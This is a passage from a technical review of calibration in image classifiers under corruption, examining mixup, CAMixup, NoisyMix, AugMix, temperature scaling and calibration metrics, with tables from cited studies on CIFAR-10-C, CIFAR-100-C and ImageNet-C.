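Whether the drop in confidence helps depends on how overconfident the classifier was. With few examples per dimension, $\hat\theta$ picks up noise from the training set, which makes it too long and the confidences too extreme. The factor that would calibrate the classifier perfectly is approximately

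$$\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2 + \sigma^2 p/n}$$

If $\|\theta^*\|^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1 and there are two training examples per dimension, the right factor is 1/1.5, or 2/3, which happens to be the factor mixup gives at $\alpha = 1$. With 100 examples per dimension, the right factor is 0.99, and mixup at the same $\alpha$ makes the classifier underconfident.

Mixup also changes what real networks learn and how accurate they become, but Zhang, Deng and colleagues saw the same general pattern when they trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 1$. Mixup consistently lowered ECE for large networks and sometimes raised it for small ones. They also proved that, in their model, the benefit persists when the class centres shift moderately between training and test.

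### Ensembles trained with mixup

Wen and colleagues found that adding mixup to an ensemble worsened its calibration on clean images, even though mixup and ensembles each tend to improve calibration on their own. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with $\alpha = 1$ and tested three kinds of ensemble: four separate networks (a deep ensemble), four networks that share most of their weights (BatchEnsemble), and 20 dropout runs of one network. Mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated on the clean CIFAR test sets.

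The cause is accumulated underconfidence. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence can't exceed their average confidence, and it is lower if they disagree. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Both changes improve calibration when the members are overconfident. But suppose mixup produces four members that are each 85% confident and 90% accurate. Their ensemble might be 93% accurate, but it can be at most 85% confident, so the gap grows from 5 points to at least 8.

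Wen and colleagues argue that mixup conflates two kinds of uncertainty. Softened labels imply that the images themselves are ambiguous, but most benchmark images are not. The other kind is uncertainty about which network is right, which an ensemble already expresses through disagreement among its members. If this explanation is correct, other methods that soften labels should also worsen the calibration of ensembles. Label smoothing did raise the ECE of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially when it moved 20% or more of each label to other classes.

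The correction, CAMixup, compares the network's average confidence with its accuracy on held-out images of each class after every pass through the training data. In the next pass, it applies mixup only to the classes on which the network was overconfident. In a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships, which are easier, in fewer than 10%.

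| ECE | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Clean CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 1.8% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| with mixup | 6.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| with CAMixup | 1.2% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| with mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| with CAMixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |

Mixup's underconfidence does little harm on corrupted images because, as Wen and colleagues point out, networks become more overconfident as the corruption gets stronger. For BatchEnsemble, CAMixup removed the harm mixup did to calibration on clean images and kept nearly all of the improvement on corrupted ones. For deep ensembles, it removed only part of the harm. On ImageNet, mixup raised the ECE of a BatchEnsemble only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and CAMixup lowered it to 1.5%. Two other estimators of calibration error, designed to avoid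 the bias of ECE, gave the same rankings on CIFAR-10.

AugMix combined better with ensembles. A deep ensemble trained with it had an ECE of 0.6% on clean CIFAR-10 and 3.3% on CIFAR-10-C, and adding mixup raised these to 2.7% and 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, AugMix halved the deep ensemble's ECE on corrupted images but raised it from 2.1% to 5.1% on clean ones.

### Stronger mixing

The argument that underconfidence is harmless on corrupted images holds only if corruption lowers accuracy substantially. If a network stays accurate, there is little overconfidence for mixup to offset, and its low confidence is a calibration error on corrupted images too. This seems to have happened to NoisyMix, which blends features inside the network, adds noise and trains for stable predictions, in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. With an 18-layer network, it classified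 about 91.5% of CIFAR-10-C correctly, against 75.5% for ordinary training, yet its ECE was 20.8% against 17.6%. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, a network with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 8.5 points on average, so at least 12 of the 20.8 points must be underconfidence.

This was an extreme case. Ordinary mixup had an ECE of 12.4% on the same test, which is better than no mixup. NoisyMix also beat ordinary training on CIFAR-100-C, and on both corrupted sets when the model was a Wide ResNet instead.

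The paper also varied the mixing strength $\alpha$ for the 18-layer network.

| $\alpha$ | Mixup, clean CIFAR-10 | Mixup, CIFAR-10-C | NoisyMix, clean CIFAR-10 | NoisyMix, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 10.1% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.4 | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| 0.6 | 11.3% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 1.0 | 14.7% | 12.6% | 20.4% | 21.2% |

For NoisyMix, going from the weakest to the strongest setting multiplied the ECE on corrupted images by five without changing accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose by two points, but the ECE rose from 4.1% to 21.7%. Mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$ was better calibrated than ordinary training on both clean and corrupted images. A small drop in confidence could produce this improvement, because the ordinary network's ECE on clean images was 3.3%.

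The paper's remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which trains a network for the worst dataset within a small distance of the real one. In practice, this adds a penalty to the loss when small changes to the pixels would change the loss sharply. At $\alpha = 1$, the penalty cut mixup's ECE from 14.0% to 7.5% on clean images and from 12.4% to 7.3% on CIFAR-10-C. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it cut ECE from 2.5% to 1.1% on clean images but raised it from 10.1% to 11.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.5% to 10.7% on CIFAR-100-C. The penalty may have removed some underconfidence that had been useful on corrupted images. All of these results come from a single random seed, so differences of about one point are weak evidence.

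### Mixup after temperature scaling

If mixup only lowers confidence, temperature scaling should cancel its advantage. Fitting a separate temperature for each network on clean held-out images gives each one roughly the right overall confidence on clean data. Each network's remaining calibration error on corrupted images then depends on how far its accuracy and confidence each fall.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the figures needed for this test in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. They trained a 121-layer network with several methods, using $\alpha = 0.3$ for mixup, and fitted the temperatures on a held-out tenth of the training images. The results are averages over 15 corruptions, five severities and three training runs.

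| Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1% | 23.51% | 17.16% | 48.4% | 41.21% | 13.31% |
| Label smoothing | 73.7% | 16.42% | 18.36% | 51.4% | 19.47% | 16.20% |
| Mixup | 75.4% | 14.80% | 17.81% | 53.4% | 12.43% | 16.32% |
| AugMix | 82.5% | 11.03% | 8.51% | 59.9% | 16.14% | 7.84% |

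Before temperature scaling, mixup's calibration error was almost 9 points lower than ordinary training's on CIFAR-10-C and almost 29 points lower on CIFAR-100-C. After scaling, it was 0.7 points higher on the first and 3 points higher on the second, even though mixup was more accurate on both. Scaling made mixup's calibration worse on corrupted images, presumably because the network was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on corrupted images too.

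Label smoothing is a useful comparison because it doesn't alter the images, so it can't have made the network familiar with anything that looks like a corruption. It still cut raw ECE by 7 points on CIFAR-10-C and by more than half on CIFAR-100-C, but after scaling it too did worse than ordinary training. Of the three methods, only AugMix still did better than ordinary training after scaling, by 8.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.5 on CIFAR-100-C. It was also much more accurate than the others, which could account for some of that advantage.

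The same network gave a different result on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a corrupted set with 200 classes. Mixup still had a much lower ECE after temperature scaling, at 16.8% against 36.2% for the ordinary network. But scaling had raised the ordinary network's ECE even on clean images, from 8.3% to 15.0%, so the fitted temperature was poor and the comparison provides little evidence about mixup.

Mixup without scaling was still slightly better than ordinary training with scaling on both CIFAR sets, by 2.4 and 0.9 points. An engineer who expects mostly corrupted images and can't collect any in advance might therefore prefer to leave a mixup network unscaled. Calibration on clean images would be worse, and the engineer could make a similar trade with an ordinary network by setting the temperature higher than is best for clean images.

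Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, had already found that mixup usually makes networks "less calibratable", meaning worse calibrated than ordinary networks after both are corrected with a method such as temperature scaling. They attribute this to the penalty that softened labels place on confidence. Their remedy trains the network on blended images but lets it learn from the original labels. They report that this solved the calibration problem and made the networks more accurate than ordinary mixup did. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that mixup can leave networks worse calibrated than ordinary training does after scaling.

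The early results for mixup didn't show this because Thulasidasan and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their main comparison, to see the effect of softened labels during training, and reported it separately. CAMixup doesn't remove the need for a correction suited to corrupted images either. Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to it improved calibration on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

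### The case that mixup does more

Mixup's labels depend only on the blending weight, not on how ambiguous each blend is, so they may not teach a network about real uncertainty. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog may look like a cat behind a faint reflection, but its label still gives dog a 30% probability, which the image doesn't justify. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023) make the general objection in *RankMixup* that mixed labels may not match the true distribution of the mixed images. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) adds that blended pictures differ so much from real photographs that what a network learns about confidence from them hardly carries over.

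Two results are nevertheless hard to explain by a uniform drop in confidence. First, Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on unfamiliar images and found that it made confidence much better at distinguishing familiar images from pure noise. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence would not change how the images rank, so mixup must have lowered confidence more for noise than for familiar images. However, the gain was small for photographs of unfamiliar classes, and neither test used corrupted versions of familiar images.

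The second is CAMixup's result with BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100. The ECE on corrupted images fell by 10 points, from 19.1% to 8.9%, and the clean ECE fell slightly. Lowering confidence by 10 points on every image would have left the ensemble clearly underconfident on clean images. But accuracy on CIFAR-100-C also rose, from 54.1% to 59.7%, and each extra point of accuracy reduces overconfidence by a point if confidence stays the same. Higher accuracy could explain about half of the improvement, and a small drop in confidence much of the rest.

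*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) makes the theoretical case, using data in which some inputs could belong to more than one class. For example, suppose 1,000 classes are arranged in pairs, where the two classes of each pair overlap and an input in the overlap is equally likely to belong to either. The correct probabilities for that input are 0.5 for each class in the pair and zero for the other 998. An ordinary network that has memorized its training labels gives nearly 1 to the class of the nearest training example and about equally little to all the others. Temperature scaling can lower the 1 to 0.5, but it then spreads the other half over 999 classes, about 0.0005 each, instead of giving it to the second class of the pair.

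Chidambaram and Ge prove that this failure persists even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. With many classes and substantial overlap, the scaled network does no better than random guessing. Mixup can avoid the problem because blends of nearby examples from two overlapping classes fall inside the overlap and carry a mix of both labels. A network trained on these blends has to change its predictions between the examples, so it can't extend each memorized label to its surroundings.

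Their proof needs a modified mixup that blends $d+1$ examples at a time, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR images, which have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, that means blending 3,073 images. They conjecture that two are enough for real networks. In their experiments, they created overlap by giving some training images wrong labels. Ordinary mixup was then clearly better calibrated than ordinary training, even with temperature scaling.

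The theorem uses a measure of calibration that covers all the classes, which is stricter than ECE. In the example with 1,000 classes, ECE would count a confidence of 0.5 in the overlap as perfect, however the model spread the remaining 0.5 over the other classes. The theorem also concerns classes that overlap in the training data. Heavy noise can make cats and dogs hard to tell apart in CIFAR-10-C, but mixup blends training pictures that are clean and mostly unambiguous, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for mixup on corrupted images.

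## Do calibration gains merely follow accuracy gains?

Calibration gains must partly follow accuracy gains, because calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. If an overconfident network makes fewer mistakes while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error falls, even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones. But accuracy doesn't explain every gain, since adversarial training halved the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C with hardly any gain in accuracy. AugMix is harder to judge because its accuracy rose enough to explain most or all of its calibration gain.

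### A lower bound on ECE

The average gap over all groups of predictions can't be smaller than the gap between the overall averages:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = |\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf}|$$

Overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another on the right side of the inequality, but not on the left. The two sides are equal if the network is overconfident in every group. The RMS calibration error is never smaller than the ECE, so the right side is a lower bound for it too.

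Suppose a network has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 71% on corrupted images. Its ECE is at least 14 points. If a new training method raises accuracy to 80% and leaves average confidence at 85%, the minimum possible ECE drops to 5 points. If the network is overconfident in every confidence bin, the ECE itself drops from 14 to 5. This would happen even if the network had exactly 85% confidence in every prediction, correct or not.

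*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. If confidence is a constant $q$ and accuracy is $a$, the ECE is $|a - q|$. The version of the Brier score that uses only the confidence and whether the answer was right is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$, which falls as accuracy rises whenever $q$ is above 0.5. In the example, this score falls from 0.226 to 0.163.

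However, a network that gets better at recognizing foggy images may also become more confident about them. If its confidence rose from 85% to 94% while its accuracy rose from 71% to 80%, the gap between them would still be 14 points.

### Seven training methods on CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and colleagues published accuracy and calibration results for AugMix and six other training methods. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to ordinary training.

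| Training | Corruption error | Change | RMS calibration error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0% | | 23.0% | |
| Cutout | 30.2% | +1.2 | 22.5% | −0.5 |
| CutMix | 30.3% | +1.3 | 19.6% | −3.4 |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | −1.8 | 11.9% | −11.1 |
| AutoAugment, reduced set | 26.0% | −3.0 | 17.4% | −5.6 |
| Mixup | 23.5% | −5.5 | 11.4% | −11.6 |
| AugMix | 12.5% | −16.5 | 8.5% | −14.5 |

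If the networks were overconfident throughout and their confidence had stayed the same, the gain in calibration would roughly equal the gain in accuracy. For adversarial training, accuracy can explain about 2 of the 11 points of calibration gain, and the rest must come from a change in confidence. CutMix made slightly more mistakes than ordinary training but was still better calibrated. Accuracy could explain about half of the calibration gain for mixup and all of it for AugMix.

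Adversarial training also shows why better calibration without better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. On clean images, it raised the error from 5.4% to 17.3% and the RMS calibration error from 5.7% to 11.0%. Mixup showed the same pattern, which a general drop in confidence could again explain.

Across the seven methods, corruption error and calibration error are strongly correlated, at about 0.8 with or without AugMix. But seven data points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the averages hide differences between networks. AugMix cut calibration error by 18.9 points in the Wide ResNet but only 8.1 in the ResNeXt, although it cut corruption error by about 16 points in both.

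Hendrycks and colleagues did not report average confidence, so the table can't show how AugMix affected it. On corrupted images, the lower bound only narrows average confidence to between 79% and 96% with AugMix and to at most 94% with ordinary training, so AugMix could have raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

### Evidence from many models

Minderer and colleagues looked at the relation on a much larger scale, with 180 models from 16 families and 79 test sets. In every family they examined in detail, classification error and ECE were strongly correlated. For some families, a power law fitted well:

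$$\mathrm{ECE} = a \cdot \mathrm{error}^{\,k}$$

If $k$ were 1, halving the error would halve the ECE, and if $k$ were 2, it would cut the ECE to a quarter. Minderer and colleagues expected some correlation between the two, since random noise in a network's outputs causes mistakes and makes its confidence less accurate.

But each point in their analysis is one model on one test set, and the test sets range from mild to severe corruption. Much of the correlation could therefore arise because harder images worsen both accuracy and calibration. It doesn't follow that a training method that raises accuracy on the same images will also improve calibration. On clean ImageNet images, larger models in most families were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Under severe corruption, the larger models tended to be both more accurate and better calibrated.

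More pretraining data raised accuracy without a consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, a 50-layer BiT network had an ECE on clean images of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 as its pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

The families also differed consistently. At the same accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT networks, which use an older, convolutional design. Networks pretrained without labels, or with social media hashtags as labels, tended to be worse calibrated than expected from their accuracy. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained these differences. Accuracy is therefore more useful for predicting calibration within a family than across families.

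Lehmann and colleagues asked whether the ranking of their 16 networks for satellite and aerial images stays the same when conditions change. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When they cut the training set from 75% to 1% of the available data, τ was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.28 for ECE. About seven out of eight pairs of networks therefore kept their order in accuracy, but fewer than two-thirds did in calibration. If calibration simply followed accuracy, the two rankings should have been about equally stable.

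The results on corrupted images were less clear. Under moderate cloud, τ between the clean and corrupted rankings was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for ECE. Under simulated sensor noise of the same severity, τ for accuracy was also near zero, at 0.05. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 networks. Some of the instability in the ECE rankings may also come from near ties, since the networks' calibration errors on clean images were small and close together.

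Two other comparisons in the same study separate accuracy from calibration more directly. A baseline with random, untrained filters was about 10 points less accurate on clean images than the pretrained networks, but its ECE was almost the same (0.039, against 0.034 to 0.038). Under corruption, networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images were on average only slightly less accurate than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, but their ECE was higher for every corruption at every severity (0.400 against 0.241 under moderate cloud, for example). The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining may not be the cause, but the small difference in accuracy can't explain such a large difference in ECE.

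### Estimation error

ECE is also hard to compare between models of different accuracy because chance affects the estimate by different amounts. Even a perfectly calibrated network will show some gap in a small group of predictions, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. Minderer and colleagues derived how much this inflates the squared gap in a group of $n_i$ predictions:

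$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. Confidence hardly varies within a narrow group, so the expression is close to accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / $n_i$. With 100 predictions per group, a perfectly calibrated network would appear off by about 5 points in a group with 50% accuracy but only about 2 points in a group with 95% accuracy, so the more accurate of two perfectly calibrated networks looks better calibrated.

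For the BiT networks, Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between ECE and classification error after temperature scaling, but whether ECE rose or fell with error depended on how many groups they used to compute it.

This bias is too small to explain AugMix's result. Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each group, so at AugMix's accuracy of 87.5% the bias inflates the squared error by at most about 0.0011. Removing that would lower the RMS calibration error from 8.5% to 7.8%. The same correction for ordinary training would lower it from 23.0% to 22.5%.

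Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a different reason for caution. Their method was the most accurate in their test on CIFAR-10-C, while an ensemble had the best ECE. They point out that an accurate network makes few predictions at medium confidence, so its measured accuracy at those confidence levels is noisy, which could raise its ECE. But ECE gives small groups of predictions little weight, which limits the effect, and the formula above suggests that the bias usually favours the more accurate network.

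### Matching accuracy

One way to control for accuracy is to compare two networks at severities where they are equally accurate, for example AugMix under heavy noise and an ordinary network under mild noise. Wang and Aitchison's plot of ECE against accuracy at each severity allows this comparison. However, it means testing the two networks on different images.

Yang and colleagues propose controls that keep the test set fixed. One uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which makes their accuracy identical. Another keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Bringing AugMix's accuracy of 87.5% down to the ordinary network's 71% would mean multiplying the weight of each correct prediction by 0.81 and each wrong prediction by 2.32, then recomputing the ECE.

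They applied these controls to language models, comparing small models with large ones and models with and without extended reasoning. Only 28% of 120 comparisons kept the same winner across the two controls and a third, in which both models rate the same candidate answers.

Reweighting can bias the comparison against the more accurate model, though. Suppose two networks are perfectly calibrated, one with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, the other with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy. Reweighting the first to 70% accuracy leaves its confidence at 90%, so it looks 20 points overconfident. This effect may explain some of the reversals, and reweighting would carry the same risk in a comparison of AugMix with ordinary training.

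Another option is to change the calibration measure. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) uses one that compares the whole predicted distribution with the true one and depends less on how a model's predictions are spread. The paper reports more consistent rankings than with earlier measures, but this measure doesn't remove the link between accuracy and calibration.

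### Recalibration on clean images

Another control is to apply temperature scaling to each network before comparing them. Minderer and colleagues showed why this matters by training networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before scaling, the smoothed networks had the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C, and the best amount of smoothing depended on corruption severity. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing was best calibrated at every severity.

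In experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the same control removed mixup's advantage on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C but not AugMix's. However, the AugMix network was much more accurate than the ordinary one. If both networks were overconfident throughout, adding each network's ECE to its accuracy gives an estimate of its average confidence.

| After temperature scaling | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
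|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10-C | 74.1% | 17.2% | 91.3% |
| AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | 82.5% | 8.5% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100-C | 48.4% | 13.3% | 61.7% |
| AugMix, CIFAR-100-C | 59.9% | 7.8% | 67.7% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the implied confidence is almost the same for both networks, so the accuracy gain would explain nearly all of the calibration gain. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix's confidence seems to have risen about half as much as its accuracy. The recalibration results therefore show that AugMix does more than lower confidence, but not that it improves calibration beyond what its accuracy gain would bring.

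### The parts of the Brier score

The Brier score can separate the two effects if one splits it into its parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall class frequencies. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so its uncertainty is 0.90, the same as the random guesser's score. Discrimination is how much a network's predictions would improve on that score if they were perfectly calibrated.

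In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) used this split to re-examine a form of histogram binning, a recalibration method that had come out best on a measure of calibration error alone. It replaces each class probability with the frequency observed for similar probabilities on held-out images. Resin compared it with a smoothed form of isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from predicted to observed frequencies. The results are averages over seven networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, converted to the scale from 0 to 2.

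| Recalibration | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.0063 | 0.828 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.183 | 0.0009 | 0.718 | 89.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.076 | 0.0047 | 0.828 | 95.0% |

Histogram binning had by far the lowest miscalibration, but it more than doubled both the Brier score and the number of mistakes. On CIFAR-100, it cut accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. The split requires only predictions and labels, so researchers could apply it to AugMix on CIFAR-10-C to see how much of its better score comes from discrimination.

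Recalibration can't substitute for better discrimination. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that adjusting the probabilities after training reduces only the miscalibration part of the score. Recovering information that the network discarded between the image and its output requires a different network.

Minderer and colleagues controlled for accuracy in the Brier score in a different way. They fitted a straight line that predicts each model's score from its classification error, then measured how far the actual score was above or below the line. The differences between model families were largely the same as with ECE, so accuracy alone doesn't explain them.

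### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A further control measures how often a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Neither a gain in accuracy nor a uniform drop in confidence changes this rate by itself. For example, a network that is 85% confident about every prediction scores 50%, which is chance level, whether its accuracy is 71% or 80%.

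Lehmann and colleagues tested a practical version of this, in which the network declines to classify the images it is least confident about. On clean images, this raises accuracy on the remaining images. As corruption became more severe, the benefit of leaving out the least confident 10% shrank to zero, and for a few networks became slightly negative. They also measured how far each network's ordering of its predictions was from the best possible one, with lower scores being better. The score rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud. It isn't fully independent of accuracy either. Under severe sensor noise it improved again, but only because the networks were wrong so often that there was little left to rank.

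Ranking and calibration also deteriorate partly independently on medical images. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measured how well pretrained networks rank the classes, for example diseased above healthy, and how much this ranking and the ECE worsen under corruption. Over 43 combinations of network and dataset, the correlation between the two declines was 0.63, so one explains only about 40% of the variation in the other. On skin images, two networks still ranked the classes well under corruption while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094.

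A calibration gain that comes entirely from higher accuracy can still be valuable to users. Minderer and colleagues calculated the total cost of mistakes and of cases referred to a human for two models, one with a 3-point lower classification error and the other with a 3-point lower ECE. The more accurate model had the lower total cost in most practical settings.

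## How does similarity between augmentations and test corruptions produce gains?

Training on a distortion makes a network more accurate on images with that distortion, and often on images with similar ones. If an augmentation looks like a test corruption, a network can do better on CIFAR-10-C without training on any of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Researchers have mainly measured this effect on accuracy, but it matters for calibration too, since higher accuracy could explain nearly all of AugMix's calibration gain on CIFAR-10-C.

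### Training on blur

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took a 16-layer network already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained it for three more passes on sharp and blurred ones. They simulated several kinds of blur. Defocus spreads each pixel evenly over a disk, linear motion spreads it along a straight line, and camera shake spreads it along a random curved path. The figures below are the share of images whose correct class was among the network's five most probable. Mild defocus uses a disk of radius 4 pixels, and strong defocus uses one of radius 8.

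| Test images | No blur in training | Sharp and mild defocus | Sharp and strong defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Mild defocus | 81.5% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 79.6% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Linear motion | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

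Training on camera shake raised accuracy on strong defocus by 21 points, and training on strong defocus raised accuracy on camera shake by more than 10. But defocus training slightly lowered accuracy on linear motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues think this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while linear motion removes it in only one. The network trained only on strong defocus did very badly on sharp images, so whether the training set still contains clean images matters a great deal.

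Hendrycks and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that networks memorize the particular corruptions they train on, which is one reason AugMix varies its operations so much. Their conclusion is stronger than that of Vasiljevic and colleagues, who reported "a fair amount of generalization" between degrees and types of blur. Most of the results in the table support Vasiljevic and colleagues.

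### Training on noise

The evidence for memorization in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) is much stronger. Geirhos and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained nine 50-layer networks from scratch, each on only one kind of image, such as greyscale, low-contrast, rotated or noisy images. On the distortion used in their training, these networks clearly beat human observers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. On other distortions, the training helped in a few cases and did harm in others.

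Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people. The first adds a random amount to every pixel, and the second turns random pixels black or white. But a network trained on either one was close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on eight kinds of image at once, each without one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with 6.25% for chance and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

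Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, replied that noise training does generalize if the noise has the right strength, and objected that Geirhos and colleagues had used far more severe noise. At its strongest, the uniform noise had a standard deviation of about 0.52, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and was added to images already reduced to 30% contrast. The salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

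Rusak and colleagues took a 50-layer network that already classified ImageNet well and fine-tuned it on batches in which half the images were clean and half had Gaussian noise. Of the many noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best. That is close to the maximum in the earlier experiment, but here the pictures kept their full contrast, so the noise was less than a third as strong relative to the picture.

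Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so the informative result is accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that aren't noise. Average accuracy on these rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after). Accuracy rose by 11 points on frosted glass, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression, but did not change on brightness or contrast and fell by 2 points on fog.

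Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on the five noise strengths that ImageNet-C uses. Its accuracy on the three noise corruptions was about 65%, compared with 58% for the network trained at a strength of 0.5, but on the other 12 corruptions it was only 45.2%, compared with 47.1%. Matching the test more closely therefore improved accuracy on noise but reduced the benefit elsewhere. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average over all 15 corruptions, which was 49.2% for the network trained on ImageNet-C's noise strengths and 49.4% for the other.

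Other results from Rusak and colleagues also contradict the idea that networks learn only the exact noise they see. Training on speckle noise, one of the benchmark's four extra corruptions, roughly doubled accuracy on impulse noise, from 24% to 49%, even though impulse noise resembles the salt-and-pepper noise that networks had handled badly before. In another experiment, they trained a small second network to generate the noise that most misled the classifier. When they let this noise form small clumps instead of varying independently from pixel to pixel, accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, which they attribute to the clumps' resemblance to snowflakes.

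A test on CIFAR-10-C comes closest to repeating the experiment with one noise left out. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on all the corruptions they could reproduce except one, at the same severity as the test, then tested them on that one. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% with ordinary training to 90%, and accuracy on frosted glass rose from 57% to 85%. The training set usually included corruptions similar to the missing one, such as shot and speckle noise for impulse noise. On fog and brightness, where ordinary training already did well, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

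These experiments differ in too many ways (noise strength, clean images, starting point, dataset) to show exactly why Geirhos and colleagues found so little transfer, but they do show that transfer can be large between similar distortions of moderate strength. Rusak and colleagues saw that this could matter for AugMix. Its designers had excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions but kept posterizing, which produces pictures that look much like heavily compressed JPEGs. Rusak and colleagues supported this comparison only with example pictures.

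### Blur from shifted copies

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested the objection systematically. They first trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of operation from AugMix, such as rotation or posterizing. As in AugMix, they overlaid several randomly altered copies of each picture. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of the operations produces. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better than a network with ordinary training, while those trained with colour operations did no better.

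AugMix can produce an effect similar to motion blur by averaging shifted copies of an image. For example, a bright point on a black background might have brightness values of 0, 0, 240, 0, 0 along a row of pixels. Averaging this row with two copies, one shifted right by one pixel and the other by two, gives 0, 0, 80, 80, 80, which is exactly what a camera would record if it moved by two pixels during the exposure. AugMix uses random weights and shifts, so its blends are rougher than real motion blur, but they smear edges in much the same way. Banning blurring operations doesn't prevent this, because the blur comes from combining operations that don't blur the image on their own.

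### Minimal sample distance

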